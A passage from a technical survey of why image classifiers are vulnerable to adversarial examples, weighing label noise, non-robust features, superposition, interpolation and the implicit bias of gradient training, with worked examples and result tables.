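Their explanation is that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours that a wrong label could make vulnerable to adversarial attack. In CIFAR-10, the images that annotators mislabelled had higher memorisation scores (a measure much like self-influence) than average.

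Suppose, for example, that half of all inputs belong to 10 common types and half to 10,000 rare ones, and that an attacker can move an input anywhere within its type. If 5% of the labels in a training set of 2,000 examples are wrong at random, about 50 of the wrong labels fall on common types, or 5 per type. Nearly every common type then contains a mislabelled example, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable. If the same 100 or so wrong labels all fall on rare types instead, each makes at most 0.005% of inputs vulnerable, and together they make about 0.5% vulnerable.

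Annotators also tend to confuse classes that look alike, so the examples they mislabel may lie closer to the true boundary, where a network can fit them by bending its decision boundary slightly. The memorisation scores do not rule out this alternative, and both effects may contribute.

### How much vulnerability wrong labels explain

If replacing the original CIFAR-10 labels with human labels that disagree with them on 9% of images hardly changes adversarial error, the much rarer mistakes in the original labels are unlikely to be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. Label noise is an even less likely explanation for MNIST, which has only a handful of known wrong labels.

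Sanyal and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone would make them, and that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a model robust. They also constructed a problem with entirely correct labels on which every accurate linear classifier has some adversarial error that a differently shaped boundary would avoid. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on two spheres, also without wrong labels, and it still had errors close to its inputs.

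Fitted label noise is therefore a proven cause of vulnerability, and a strong one when many labels are wrong at random. It probably accounts for only a small part of the problem in standard image datasets. The experiments with added noise may be more informative about how networks fit difficult points in general. A few randomly labelled points made most test images much easier to attack, even though the points were too far from those images for any attacker to reach. A network that has to bend its boundary sharply around correctly labelled points could have the same weakness.

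## 2019–2026: the rival explanation from useful but fragile features

Overfitting, tilted boundaries and leftover weights are all faults in how a classifier fits its data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that a classifier can also be vulnerable because it has learned its task well. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class in both training and new images, but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns alongside the ears and tails that people notice. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns without changing the ears and tails.

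### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, and δ for a perturbation within the attacker's budget, a feature is:

- useful if E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the class;
- robustly useful if E[ min over δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still correlates with the class after the worst allowed perturbation;
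- useful but non-robust if it is useful, with ρ clearly above zero, but not robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

A small change to the earlier boundary-tilting example shows the difference between robust and non-robust features. The coordinate u is still normally distributed around −1 or +1 with standard deviation 0.5. The coordinate v, which previously carried no information, now has mean −0.01 in class A and +0.01 in class B, with standard deviation 0.01. Both coordinates are useful, with correlations with the class label of 0.89 for u and 0.71 for v. If the attacker can change either by 0.1, the worst-case value falls only to 0.80 for u, which makes it a robust feature, but to −6.4 for v, which makes it a non-robust one.

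| Boundary | Test error | Distance from class centre | Adversarial error, ℓ2 budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 (ignores v) | 2.3% | 1 | 3.6% |
| u + 25v = 0 (uses both) | 1.3% | 0.05 | 99% |

The second boundary is almost the same line as the overfitted one in the earlier example, where the tilt came from fitting two stray training points and raised the test error. In this example, the tilt lowers the test error. The line u + 25v = 0 is the Bayes classifier for these data, so no other boundary does better, and more examples or cleaner labels would only bring a trained classifier closer to it.

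Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to such data when each class is normally distributed with covariance Σ, the matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. Ordinary training learns Σ itself. Adversarial training learns the same class centres, but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the budget grows. The formula comes from an approximation that becomes exact only in many dimensions, but the example shows its effect. With 1/λ = 0.01, the classifier treats v as if its variance were 0.011 instead of 0.0001, while the variance of u hardly changes. The weight on v falls from 25 times that on u to about a quarter of it. Adversarial error drops to 3.6%, and test error goes back up to 2.2%.

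Sanyal and colleagues attributed the accuracy lost in adversarial training to rare training examples that the robust model does not fit. If the feature account is right, accuracy also falls because the robust model does not use patterns that would have helped it on typical images.

### Rebuilding the training images

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network would predict the label. For each image x, they took another randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to x, then gave the result x's label. They trained a new network on these images with standard training and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using a network with standard training instead of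 the adversarially trained one.

| Training images | Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Both rebuilt sets keep the original labels, including any wrong ones, so wrong labels cannot explain why one produced a much more robust network than the other. The architecture and the ordinary training procedure cannot explain it either. The result is weaker evidence about where the fragile patterns come from. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that the method is a kind of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, so the rebuilt images may pass on some of the robust network's behaviour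 without isolating a natural category of features.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The experiment that bears most directly on overfitting runs in the other direction, with training images in which only the fragile patterns match the label:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
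3. Perturb the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, using 100 attack steps, so that the network predicts the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, it is a photograph of a cat labelled "deer".
5. Train a new network on these images alone.
6. Test the new network on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
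|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and insects, and the perturbation budget here was 3. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because random guessing scores 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if every original class has the same number of test images.

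In the version with random targets, the new network could still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned class restores a weak correlation. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such correlations could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

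This cannot help when the target is the next class. Every image labelled "deer" still looks like a cat after a perturbation of 0.1, so a network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary cats deer and score close to 0%. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something in the perturbations that also exists in unmodified photographs.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) pointed out that a training set can look normal to anyone inspecting it and still cause a network to misclassify ordinary test images. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but keeps its correct label, the symmetry of the labels implies that a network trained on these images will assign ordinary test images to the class before the correct one 43.7% of the time.

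### Why fitted noise would not teach a new network

If adversarial examples came only from overfitting, the experiment should have failed, as the same six researchers explained in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). An overfitted network gives weight to a pattern that happens to match the labels in its training sample but doesn't predict the class of new images. An attacker can exploit that pattern, and a second network trained on the resulting adversarial examples will learn to rely on it too. But the pattern isn't linked to the class in unmodified test images, so the second network should do no better than chance on them.

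Ilyas and colleagues directed this argument particularly at Tanay and Griffin, who had suggested that better regularisation might remove adversarial examples. A pattern that predicts the class of new images is not just noise in the training data, so a method that only prevents a model from fitting noise should not be expected to remove it.

Shared patterns also offer a simple explanation for transfer, including the 2013 finding that perturbations fool networks trained on a separate half of MNIST. Two samples from the same source contain the same faint patterns, so networks trained on them are likely to use those patterns, and reversing the patterns fools both networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. After ordinary training, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned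 most from these images. A correlation across five architectures is weak evidence, but it is in the direction that the feature account predicts.

The experiment shows that perturbations contain something that generalises, but not how much of the vulnerability this component causes. A perturbation could combine a real pattern with a quirk of the attacked network, and a new network could learn the pattern even if the quirk was the main reason the perturbation fooled the old one.

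### Adversarial examples without shared features

Nakkiran set out to produce perturbations that contain only the quirk. He attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and at every step he also required ten other ResNet-18s, trained from different random starting weights, to keep giving the correct class. In symbols, the attack minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

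where L is the loss, f is the network under attack and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others. A pattern that all the networks use would push the ten towards the target class as well, so the attack has to avoid it. The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent. The last two columns come from a repeat of the relearning experiment with the next class as the target.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Relearning: correct class | Relearning: next class |
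|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned the visible content instead, and classified cats as deer because the cats in its training set were labelled deer. With ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, the new network's predictions matched the visible content on 40.4% of test images and the faint patterns on 23.7%. The original result therefore holds, but its size depends on the attack and the training settings.

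The success rates matter more for the debate than the relearning figures. Within the same budget (8/255 for ℓ∞, and a generous 2.5 for ℓ2), an attacker barred from using shared features succeeds nearly as often as one allowed to use them. A network that stopped using fragile features would presumably still be vulnerable at these budgets.

This result is not evidence for overfitted pockets, although people sometimes cite it that way, because Nakkiran trained all the networks on the same CIFAR-10 images. If a wrong label created a pocket in every network, the ten others would share it and the attack would have to avoid it. The remaining faults are specific to one network's random starting weights and training run, which fits the earlier account of slopes left over from the initial weights better than it fits memorised labels.

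Nakkiran tested overfitting on a separate artificial problem. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist any ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.9. After a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The data contain no fragile pattern that predicts the class, so the vulnerability comes entirely from how the network fitted them.

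He also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a second function with the same value on every real image and a completely different value a tiny step away from the data manifold. This second function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features under this definition, and the term is uninformative about the data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition is too loose to exclude such functions, but replied that a function of this kind could not produce their experimental result, because its only predictive part is the robust one, and in the next-class images that part is associated with the wrong class.

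Responding to the rest of Nakkiran's article, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They said they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would not be enough, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They also noted that when they added Nakkiran's examples to their comparison of relearning and transfer, the new point fell on the same trend line, with almost no transfer and almost no relearning.

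### Controlled comparisons of several causes

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to compare proposed causes by changing one factor at a time. They measured robustness only with the fast gradient sign method, because a stronger attack would have defeated every classifier and hidden the differences between them. Most of their results are plots of accuracy and confidence against attack strength.

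| Factor they varied | Data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of weight decay | MNIST | Accuracy curves kept crossing; only confidence differed consistently |
| Whether the class probabilities must add up to 1 | MNIST | Without the constraint, confidence was lower; accuracy was higher for ε below about 0.1 and lower above it |
| Whether training included the hardest images | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy was higher without them, and slightly lower on clean images |
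| Number of classes, from 2 to 10 | MNIST | Accuracy fell as they added classes, even with 10,000 training images each time |
| Distance between classes relative to the spread within them | Three sets of 11 classes | Accuracy was higher when the classes were farther apart |

The test with hard images comes closest to the overfitting account. Li and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs and marked the training images that all ten consistently got wrong. They then trained a larger network without those images and compared it with one trained on the full set and one trained with the same number of images removed at random. The random control shows that the choice of images mattered, not just the size of the training set. But the hard images would include both wrongly labeled images and unusual photographs with correct labels, and the experiment cannot determine which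 kind caused the harm. The feature account could also explain the result, if a network needs faint patterns to fit images whose visible content is misleading.

To compare distances, they trained a ResNet-50 on three datasets with 1,000 training images per class. The classes in the first were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so they differed only in tone. The second used ordinary ImageNet categories, and the third used bands of brightness filled with random pixels. The network was least robust on the styles and most robust on the bands, and overlapping the bands reduced its robustness. Because the architecture was the same throughout, the results support the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the data matter. They don't isolate the effect of distance, since a dataset of random pixels also differs from one of photographs in almost every other way.

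Li and colleagues also replaced the network's final layer with one that compares an input's internal representation with learned reference patterns, and accuracy under a one-step attack rose. Because such an attack relies on the gradient at a single point, accuracy may have risen only because the new layer made the gradient less informative. They concluded that geometric causes are more direct and that statistical causes mostly inflate the confidence of wrong predictions. They listed non-robust features among the existing explanations but did not test them, so their experiments cannot show whether fragile features or overfitting is the better explanation.

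### Are the features real?

Later research has mostly examined how far non-robust features deserve to be called features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them under other training methods, including learning without labels, and found that they were not really useful there. If so, they are more like shortcuts for labelled classification than general properties of images. That weakens the claim in the 2019 title, but it does not support the overfitting explanation, because a shortcut that works on new test images is not fitted noise.

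*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary models. This finding is compatible with the 2019 definitions, because a feature can be useful on average and still indicate the wrong class for particular images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical scans. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, a distinction similar to one the two sides had agreed on in 2019.

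### Interference between features

The interference that Stevinson and colleagues proposed as a reason for transfer could also be what makes features fragile. In superposition, as researchers call the crowding of features into too few dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

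Interference on feature j is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by its overlap with j. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.05. The direct change to feature j is 0.05, but the overlaps add 100 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that many small pixel changes add up, but here the network's internal geometry determines which changes do.

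Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input contains separate evidence for each class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. This let them calculate the true class of a perturbed input exactly, which is impossible with photographs, and so count only genuine errors. A linear network had to pass the evidence through a layer whose number of dimensions they varied. They compared the perturbations found by an ordinary attack with those predicted by the interference formula, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for random ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes and 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each limit on perturbation size produced no adversarial examples.

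The labels were correct by construction, so this vulnerability does not need label noise. It also differs from the 2019 account in that each feature is sound and becomes fragile only because the network has stored it in a direction that is not perpendicular to the others. Whether adversarial examples transferred between two networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs varied independently, 33% when they varied in pairs, and 98% when correlations across all the inputs forced networks into nearly the same arrangement.

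The evidence is weaker on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the angles between class directions in the last layer predict how an attack changes the scores of the non-target classes. With the ten classes represented in 2 dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though earlier layers may also contribute.

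Their result on weight decay fits poorly with the overfitting account. Without any imposed bottleneck, raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6, and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay is a standard remedy for overfitting, yet here it increased the influence of interference on attacks. But the correlation describes the shape of successful perturbations, not how many succeed, so it does not show that weight decay made the network easier to fool.

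Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. They found that networks with more superposition were mostly more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they estimated the active features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features. A many-step attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so the causal claim remains untested for image classifiers. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the 2019 account by hypothesizing that adversarial training discards non-robust features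 both because attackers can flip them and because they interfere heavily with other features.

### Telling fragile features from overfitted pockets

Gorton and Lewis argue that interference would also let a network learn from images that look mislabelled, because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features. Relearning therefore cannot distinguish fragile patterns in the data from sound features that a network stores badly, though it can distinguish both from overfitted pockets. Nakkiran's black and white squares are the clearest case of a pocket-like fault, and the only real pattern in them is overall brightness. A network trained on perturbed squares with swapped labels should learn to label black squares as white, so its accuracy on correctly labelled squares should be close to 0%. The same procedure gave 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

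A sharper test would combine relearning with added label noise. One network would learn from the usual CIFAR-10 labels and another from the same images with, say, 10% of the labels randomised, until it had fitted them all. Each would then be used to make perturbed images, with the same limit on perturbation size, for training a new network. If the noisy network's extra vulnerability comes from pockets around chance errors, the new network trained on its images should classify unseen photographs much less accurately than the other new network. If fitting the noise makes the network rely more on real but fragile patterns, the two new networks should be about equally accurate.

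## 2020–2024: vulnerable fits to correctly labelled data

Exact fitting could make image classifiers vulnerable even if wrong labels explain little of the vulnerability, because it might also cause errors when every label is correct. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups proved that models that fit correct labels perfectly can still misclassify points close to most inputs. In some of these models, the score varies too much between training points. In others, the decision boundary is so simple that it passes closer to the data than necessary, which is not overfitting in the ordinary sense.

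### A fit that keeps too little of the true signal

Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai (2021), in *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model*, looked for the simplest case of the first kind. The model's input is a single number, so high input dimension cannot be the cause of the adversarial examples. There is no label noise, and the model can represent the true rule exactly.

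The model has more features than training examples, so infinitely many choices of coefficients fit the labels. Narang and colleagues studied the minimum-norm fit, the one with the smallest coefficients. Gradient descent on a linear model reaches this fit if it starts from zero.

The problem appears in a small example with ten training points spaced 0.2 apart, from −1 to 0.8. The true class is +1 everywhere, and all ten points are labelled +1. The model is a weighted sum of 1,801 features: a constant, and sin(kπx) and cos(kπx) for every whole number k from 1 to 900.

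The wave cos(10πx) repeats every 0.2, so it equals 1 at every training point. So do cos(20πx), cos(30πx) and the rest up to cos(900πx). These 90 waves are called aliases of the constant, because the ten samples cannot distinguish them from it. The minimum-norm fit gives all the other waves a coefficient of zero, so the score is

s(x) = c + b · [ cos(10πx) + cos(20πx) + … + cos(900πx) ]

Fitting the labels requires c + 90b = 1. The fit minimises c²/w plus the sum of the squared wave coefficients, where w sets how strongly the learner favours the constant over each wave. This gives c = w/(w + 90) and b = 1/(w + 90), so with w = 10, the constant has a coefficient of 0.1 and each alias has a coefficient of 0.01.

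At the training points, the aliases peak together and bring the score up to 1. Elsewhere they mostly cancel, leaving a score of about 0.1. But between 0.0012 and 0.0020 from each training point, on either side, they add up to less than −0.1, so the score turns negative, reaching about −0.10.

| Budget | Share of inputs with an error within reach |
|---|---|
| 0 (test error) | 0.75% |
| 0.01 | 12% |
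| 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 100% |

A score of 0.1 is a very poor estimate of a true value of 1, but it still gives the right classification because only the sign matters. Test error can therefore be low even when the fit has kept little of the true signal, and an attacker can exploit the small margin that remains.

Narang and colleagues proved that test error can go to zero while adversarial error goes to 1. With n training points and about nᵖ features, the constant feature has about nᵖ⁻¹/2 aliases. If the learner favours the constant by a factor of nᵖ⁻𐞥 and q is below 1, the fit puts most of its weight on the constant for large n, and both errors go to zero. When q is between 1 and p, the aliases get most of the weight. Test error still goes to zero, but adversarial error goes to 1 at a perturbation budget of 1/n, which is half the spacing between training points.

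With randomly placed training points, adversarial error approached 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, because the other 37% of inputs had no training point within the allowed perturbation. Polynomial features produced similar dips beside the training points.

The dips resemble the pockets of the original hypothesis, except that wrong labels don't cause them. As an explanation for adversarial photographs, they share a weakness with the label-noise theorems, because the attacker has to get very close to a training example. But in a variant with fewer features, each a random mixture of waves, the errors were as likely to be far from training points as near them.

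### Is exact fitting the culprit?

The errors in the example come from the balance between the constant and the aliases. If w is 25 instead of 10, the constant gets a coefficient of 0.22 and the score never falls below 0.04. This model also fits all ten labels exactly, but it has no errors anywhere.

Giving up the exact fit does not necessarily help, either. Ridge regression is linear regression with weight decay of strength λ, so the model no longer has to match every label. If the penalty uses the same weighting as before, the best c is still w times the best b. Every coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so the score keeps its sign at every input and the dips remain. Penalizing the slope of the score would work much better, because the constant has no slope and the aliases are steep. The resulting fit would use only the constant, which is the true rule and fits every label.

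A theorem on regression supports the view that exact fitting is harmless in principle when labels are exact. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) worked out the lowest worst-case adversarial risk that any interpolating method can achieve when the true function is smooth. Up to constant factors, this risk equals the lowest achievable without interpolating, plus an extra term. The extra term is the average, over all inputs, of the square of the largest label error among the training points within the attacker's reach, so it is zero when there are no label errors.

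Their proof takes a good smooth estimate and changes it only at, or extremely close to, the training points. They do not propose this method for practical use. The result leaves open whether ordinary training finds a comparably good fit, and the example with w = 10 shows that the minimum-norm rule may not find one.

### Ridge regression without noise

In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues found a case where ridge regression does help. The true output is a weighted sum of the inputs, y = θ* · x, where θ* has length 1 and the d inputs are independent and normally distributed. The model learns its own weights θ from n noiseless examples, where n is less than d. An attacker can add any perturbation of length up to ε that is perpendicular to θ*, so the true output doesn't change.

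They split the error in θ into two parts. One is the part of θ* that the model fails to recover. The other is the weight it puts on directions perpendicular to θ*, which are irrelevant to the output. If P is the squared length of this irrelevant weight and R is the ordinary squared error, the adversarial risk is

R + ε²P + √(8ε²PR/π)

Without an attack, missing signal and irrelevant weight raise the error equally. The attacker can exploit only the irrelevant weight, so it raises the error more as ε grows. Ridge regression removes irrelevant weight faster than it loses signal, at least at first. The values in the table come from their formulas for large n and d, with ε = 0.4.

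| Inputs per example (d/n) | Fit | Missing signal, squared | Irrelevant weight, squared | Error, no attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Interpolating | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Interpolating | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| 8 | Ridge, λ = 50 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The ridge fit is more robust in both cases, even though the labels contain no noise. But the gains are modest, and with eight inputs per example, the ridge fit achieves them by learning almost nothing. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.00 with or without an attack. Under attack, this is lower than the interpolating fit's error and almost equal to the ridge fit's. Regularisation makes the model less vulnerable here, but it cannot recover information missing from the training examples.

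Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in classification. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Each label was the sign of a single feature. A ridge penalty and early stopping each gave lower adversarial error and lower test error than training to convergence. Ordinary adversarial perturbations can push an example across the true boundary, and here they in effect mislabelled about 8% of the training data. To rule this out as the cause, the team repeated the training with perturbations that never crossed the boundary and got much the same result.

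They conjecture that the vulnerability comes from how the classifier spreads its weights. Training to convergence maximises the smallest margin over all the examples. In so many dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the classifier has to use many irrelevant inputs to raise every margin at once. An ℓ∞ attacker then gains a little from each. A weight vector of length 1 on a single input lets the attacker shift the score by at most 0.1, while one spread evenly over 8,000 inputs allows a shift of 8.9. A stronger penalty favours a good average margin instead, which the classifier can achieve with fewer inputs.

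In one of their experiments, they flipped a moderate share of the training labels and used no penalty, and adversarial error went down. This seems to conflict with the work on label noise, where the harm comes from fitting wrong labels. Here, the flipped labels made the data impossible to fit with the required margin, which kept training from reaching the harmful maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

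Donhauser and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST. Stopping training early again improved robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, because early stopping changes more than how exactly the networks fit the training data, and the cleaned data may still contain ambiguous digits.

### A boundary that is too simple

The remaining results concern classifiers whose scores do not fluctuate between training points. Sanyal and colleagues (Theorem 2) constructed data that a straight line can separate perfectly but not robustly.

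The inputs lie in discs in the plane, each with a radius of about 0.346. The two classes form parallel diagonal rows, with discs centred at (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on for one class and at (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) and so on for the other. All labels are correct.

The best straight boundary runs midway between the rows. It is about 0.354 from every centre, which leaves a gap of 0.008 between the line and the discs. A different rule rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number and classifies each point by whether their sum is odd or even. Its boundary looks like a staircase, with its nearest edges 0.5 from each centre, so the gap is 0.154.

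| Rule | Test error | Gap between boundary and data | Adversarial error, ℓ2 budget 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.008 | 14% |
| Odd or even sum | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |

The theorem guarantees an adversarial error of only 0.05% for the linear rule, but the geometry of these discs gives the much larger figure in the table. More data would not help a linear learner, because no straight line leaves a wider gap.

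Calling the straight line overfitted would be odd, because it has fewer bends than the staircase, its test error is zero, and the data contain no noise. The staircase is also simple in the statistical sense, because a learner that only has to decide whether odd sums mean class 1 or class 0 needs a single example.

Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether real networks learn boundaries that are too simple. They trained three ReLU networks of different widths and depths on a set of coloured blobs in the plane. All three produced boundaries that were much simpler than those of the nearest-neighbour rule and passed much closer to the blobs. Adversarially trained networks produced more intricate boundaries that left wider gaps around the blobs. The comparison relies on plots of two-dimensional data, so it shows that ordinary training can bias networks towards simple boundaries, but not how far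 this explains errors on photographs.

They also found a way to make the boundary more intricate without attacking the network during training. They gave every disc its own class, so the network had to separate discs that it could otherwise have left together. When they merged the classes back into two after training, the gap was wider than with ordinary two-class training but narrower than with adversarial training.

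The same idea worked on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the 100 classes, with its scores added up within each broader class, had lower adversarial error than one trained directly on the 20, at every perturbation limit tested. This fits the idea that coarse labels allow boundaries that are too simple. But the finer labels also give the network more information about each image, which alone could have improved its features.

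### Why gradient training can prefer the vulnerable network

The line in the disc example is the best a linear model can do. A neural network can represent more robust boundaries, so a vulnerable one must result from its training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training produces such vulnerable boundaries in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

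Their starting point was a known result about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose it fits every label under a standard classification loss. The direction of the weights then approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions of the following problem:

minimise the sum of all squared weights, subject to y · s(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

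A preference for small weights can reduce the distance to the decision boundary in a ReLU network, although in a linear classifier, smaller weights at a fixed score increase that distance.

Vardi and colleagues illustrated this with d training examples in d dimensions, all perpendicular to each other and of length √d. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per example, fit these labels with a score of exactly +1 or −1:

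isolating network: s(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · max(0, 2xⱼ · x/d − 1)

overlapping network: s(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ · max(0, xⱼ · x/d)

In the isolating network, the −1 inside each unit acts as a threshold, so a unit responds only to inputs that resemble its own training example, and a small perturbation cannot activate the others. The overlapping network has no thresholds. At any training example, its other units are exactly at the point of activating, so an attacker can activate all those of the opposite class with a tiny perturbation for each. The table shows the consequences for d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, where each example has a length of about 55.

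| | Isolating network | Overlapping network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 6,148 | 3,073 |
| Smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings the score to zero | 27.7 | 1.4 |
| Steepest slope close to a training example | 0.04 | 1 |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 2 | 1 |

The thresholds make the first network robust, but they count as weights, so a preference for small weights disfavours large thresholds. The example only illustrates this tendency. The theorem covers every network of this type that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights.

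For m nearly perpendicular examples, with a substantial fraction in each class, the result guarantees that a perturbation of length proportional to √(d/m) changes the prediction for every training example. If m is proportional to d, this length stays constant as d grows, even though a different network could withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d.

The perturbation is a scaled difference between the sum of all the training examples of one class and the sum of all those of the other. It is added or subtracted depending on the class of the example under attack. It therefore lies in the span of the training data, unlike the leftover initial weights discussed earlier, which matter only in directions where the data never vary. Because it depends only on the training set, the same perturbation also works on every network that training on that set might produce.

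The theorem covers only small datasets and the robustness of the training examples. In experiments with random points and random labels, the perturbation still worked with many more examples than the theorem allows, up to d¹·⁵. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much further than is usual in practice, so the bias may be weaker in ordinary networks.

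### Good test accuracy from the same bias

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test examples. Their data form k clusters whose centres are far apart and nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster have the same label. The number of training examples must be at least slightly larger than k and has no upper limit. They proved that gradient flow on the same type of network gives a small test error, even if the network has far more parameters than examples. The bias towards small weights that prevents harmful overfitting also makes the network vulnerable at test points, although a robust network exists.

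This is probably the clearest case in this line of work of a network being vulnerable without overfitting. The network has learned well by any ordinary measure, and training it on more examples from the same clusters would not make it robust.

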